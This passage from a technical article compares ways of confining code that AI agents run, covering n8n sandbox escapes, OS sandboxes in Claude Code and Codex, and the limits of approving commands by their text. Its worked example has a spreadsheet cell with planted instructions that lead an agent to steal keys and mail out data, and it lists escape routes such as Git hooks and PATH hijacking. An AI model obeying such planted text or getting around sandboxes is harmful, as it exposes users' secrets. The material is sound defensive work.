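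Researchers kept finding ways out of the language-level checks inside the runners. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25115* (2026) reports a Python escape in early February. Two more escapes followed later that month. NVD's *CVE-2026-27494 Detail* describes one in Python, where n8n had left some built-in objects within the guest's reach, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-27495* (2026) describes one in JavaScript. OSV's *CVE-2026-42234* (2026) records another Python escape in May, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-49444* (2026) records one in June. GitLab's *GHSA-jwm3-qcfw-c5pp* (2026) describes another June flaw, which let guest code get past the check on its syntax tree and reach the names in the module executing it. Van Rossum had identified that kind of access as the real difficulty with rexec.

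According to the February advisories, an attacker could take over n8n completely in internal mode, but only the runner's container and perhaps other tasks there in external mode. n8n's developers had not found a way to stop the escapes, but the container made each one much less serious. They could run the code in a separate container because a Code node needs only the data that the workflow passes to it. PostgreSQL did not have this option because its functions run inside the process that holds all the tables.

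n8n has deprecated internal mode from version 3.0, which is available as an early release, and plans to remove it. External mode costs more to run, because an installation that spreads its work over several n8n processes needs a runner container for each. n8n advises against saving that money unless the installation holds only trusted or mock data. The external runner still has a list of permitted modules and receives only selected environment variables, so the language-level restrictions remain as an inner layer.

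### How coding agents are confined

A coding agent edits a software project and runs its compilers, package managers and tests. An in-language sandbox can't confine all these programs, because they are written in many languages and each makes its own requests to the operating system. The restrictions have to apply to every process the agent starts.

An operating-system sandbox can do this because a child process inherits its parent's restrictions. Typically, the agent's commands can write only to the project folder and a temporary folder, and have little or no network access. By late 2025, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both offered such a sandbox. On a Mac, both used Seatbelt, which is built into macOS. On Linux, Claude Code used bubblewrap, a tool that gives a process a restricted view of the file system, and Codex used the kernel features Landlock, which limits file access,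 and seccomp, which limits system calls.

File restrictions and network restrictions depend on each other. A command that can read a private key and connect to any server can send the key out without changing any files. If the network is blocked but the whole disk is writable, a command can, as in Deno, add instructions to `.bashrc` that will run later with network access.

Many tasks need some network access, such as to download a library. Claude Code therefore sent traffic through a proxy, a separate process outside the sandbox that connected only to approved hosts, while Codex gave commands no network access by default. A proxy that checks only host names can't distinguish downloads from uploads. If the user approves a site where anyone can publish files, an attacker may plant instructions for the agent to upload the project there under the attacker's account. The proxy can, however, keep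 passwords and keys out of the sandbox by adding them to requests that have already left it.

Both companies also ran coding agents in isolated environments on their own servers. This keeps the agent away from the user's other files, and the user gets back a set of proposed changes. Small virtual machines isolate the code they run more strongly than containers do, and services from companies such as Blaxel and Deno have made them quick to start.

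Even a perfect sandbox around the agent doesn't protect the user who later runs the agent's code outside it. A project may contain build scripts, tests and Git hooks, which are scripts that the version-control program Git runs at certain moments, such as before saving a change. An agent confined to the project folder may be able to edit all of these. When the user next builds the project in an ordinary terminal, the agent's code runs with the user's full permissions. Perl's Safe failed in much the same way when guest code ran after its compartment had closed. The host can make hooks and settings read-only, but not the code the user asked the agent to write. Somebody has to review that code, or the user has to run it in a sandbox too.

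### Approving shell commands by their text

Many agents can run shell commands, and their hosts often decide whether to allow a command based on its text. A user might approve any command that begins with `ls` or `git status` and require a prompt for the rest. This list resembles rexec's table of names, because the host checks the name of an operation rather than what it will do.

The shell rewrites a command before running it. It replaces variables with their values and patterns with file names, and it can run one command to produce part of another. A line that begins with the harmless program `echo` may therefore start a different program before `echo` runs. To check the line correctly, the host would have to parse it exactly as the shell does. Deno's developers faced the reverse problem and needed several attempts to quote arguments so that a shell would not interpret them.

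The host can avoid the rewriting by starting the program directly, without a shell, and passing the arguments as a list, so that special characters in them have no special meaning. The agent then loses shell features such as pipes, which connect one program's output to another's input, and permitted programs can still start other programs. The search tool `find` can run a command on every file it finds. Git runs hooks and can start a text viewer named in its settings. A command that runs a project's tests will execute whatever the test files contain, and the agent may have just rewritten them. An agent that can write to a folder listed in `PATH` may also be able to replace a permitted program with its own, a weakness shared by Deno's permission to run programs.

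Unix administrators have long used restricted shells, which let a user run only certain commands. The restricted mode of Bash, a widely used Unix shell, prevents users from changing folders, altering `PATH`, naming a program by its full path or redirecting output to a file. But many text editors and viewers can start a new shell without these limits. Bash also lifts the restrictions in any shell it starts to run a script. Its manual advises administrators to offer only a few verified commands, in a folder the user can't write to, and notes that containers and similar features are more secure ways to restrict users.

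A person asked to approve each command can judge its purpose, which a list of commands can't do. But they see only the command's text, so they can't tell what tests will do from the command that runs them. People also learn to approve without reading when prompts are frequent.

It is more reliable to let the agent run any command inside an operating-system sandbox without asking, and to prompt the user only when a command needs something outside it. The user then decides whether to grant a specific permission, such as a connection to a named server. Command lists are still useful for catching mistakes that the sandbox permits, such as deleting the agent's own uncommitted work.

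### An agent analysing a spreadsheet

Suppose a user asks an agent to total last year's sales from `sales.xlsx`, a spreadsheet from a supplier. One cell contains instructions for any AI system that reads it to find passwords and send them to a web address. The user's computer holds a private key in a file and a password for a cloud service in an environment variable. The model writes code to carry out the planted instructions.

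**Interpreter restrictions.** The host uses an interpreter like that of smolagents and authorises pandas, a Python library for data analysis. The code can't import `os`, so it can't directly read environment variables or start programs. But pandas can open any file the user can and load data from web addresses, so the code can use it to read the key file and contact the attacker's server. pandas can also load pickled objects, which may run other code as they load. It would be safer for the host to open the spreadsheet itself and give the code only the rows.

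**Runtime flags.** The model writes TypeScript, and the host runs it in Deno with permission to read only `sales.xlsx` and with prompts turned off. Deno blocks the code from reading the key file or the environment variable, contacting the attacker's server, or running other programs. The code can still import modules from the few domains that Deno allows by default, unless the host turns that off. This policy is tight and takes little effort to set up, but it relies on Deno's checks being complete, and the agent can't use Python's libraries.

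**Operating-system sandbox.** The host runs ordinary Python in a process that can read only the spreadsheet and the Python installation, can write only to an empty folder and has no network access. The host must also remove the password from the environment before starting the process, because a child process normally inherits a copy of its parent's variables. The code may start other programs, but they have the same restrictions. Some sandboxes limit writing but leave the whole disk readable, so the code could read the key, though not send it directly.

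**Virtual machine.** The host copies the spreadsheet into a new virtual machine that has Python but no secrets or network connection. The code can search the whole machine and run any program there. Changes to the copy don't affect the user's original file.

| Arrangement | Files | Secrets | Network | Child processes | After a bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter, with pandas authorised | Any the user can open | Those stored in files | Addresses pandas can load | No direct way | The user's full authority |
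| Deno flags | The spreadsheet | None | Module imports only | None | The user's full authority |
| Operating-system sandbox, with limited reading | The spreadsheet, Python and one empty folder | None, if the host clears the environment | None | Yes, equally restricted | The user's authority or more, through a kernel flaw |
| Virtual machine | A copy of the spreadsheet and the machine's own files | None | None | Yes, inside the machine | The physical machine, through a hypervisor flaw |

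Now suppose the sales are in several currencies and the code needs exchange rates from a website. In the interpreter, the user might authorise `requests`, a library that can contact any address. GitLab's *CVE-2026-2654* (2026) describes a flaw in smolagents 1.24.0 that involved this library and allowed server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a host send requests for them. Such requests may reach services that are accessible only from the host's own network. In Deno, the user can allow the one website by name. The sandboxed process and the virtual machine can reach it through a proxy. The host can also fetch the rates itself and supply them with the spreadsheet, and then the code needs no network in any of the four cases.

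None of these arrangements ensures that the total is right. The planted text might contain an instruction to leave out some of the sales, and code that omits them needs no forbidden access.

The four arrangements also confine only the code, and the agent may have other tools. The code's output goes back to the model, which might be able to send email from outside the sandbox. Code with no network access could print confidential figures from the spreadsheet, and the model, still following the planted text, could mail them to the attacker. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the code has no permission to use the network, but it has authority to send data out through the agent. The host has to restrict the agent's tools as well as its code.

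### What language-level checks can still do

When a reviewed tool and code the model has just written run in one process, an operating-system sandbox can't distinguish their database queries, but a check inside the language can. For instance, the host can keep the database connection outside the sandbox and give the generated code a function that looks up one customer's orders. This protects the database even if the code takes over its whole environment, provided the function checks its arguments properly.

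Language-level checks also produce more useful error messages. When a kernel refuses a request, the program may get only a general error. An interpreter can report which import it rejected and what the model may use instead, so the model can correct the mistake on its next attempt. Limits on loops and running time stop a faulty program before it uses up the machine's resources, though the host also needs to limit the whole process in case code escapes the interpreter.

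In-language checks can also alert the defender to suspicious behavior. Ordinary code rarely needs a method such as `__subclasses__`, so an agent that suddenly calls one may be following planted instructions or trying to get around a refusal. The host can stop the task at that point. An agent that knows how to avoid the check won't trigger an alert, so the absence of alerts doesn't show that the agent's code is safe.

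An interpreter written for agents could leave sandboxed code fewer ways out than smolagents did if it used its own objects instead of Python's and allowed outside access only through functions the host supplies. Starlark works this way. Such an interpreter would start quickly and suit short programs that combine a few tools, but it would not suit a coding agent, which needs existing libraries and compilers.
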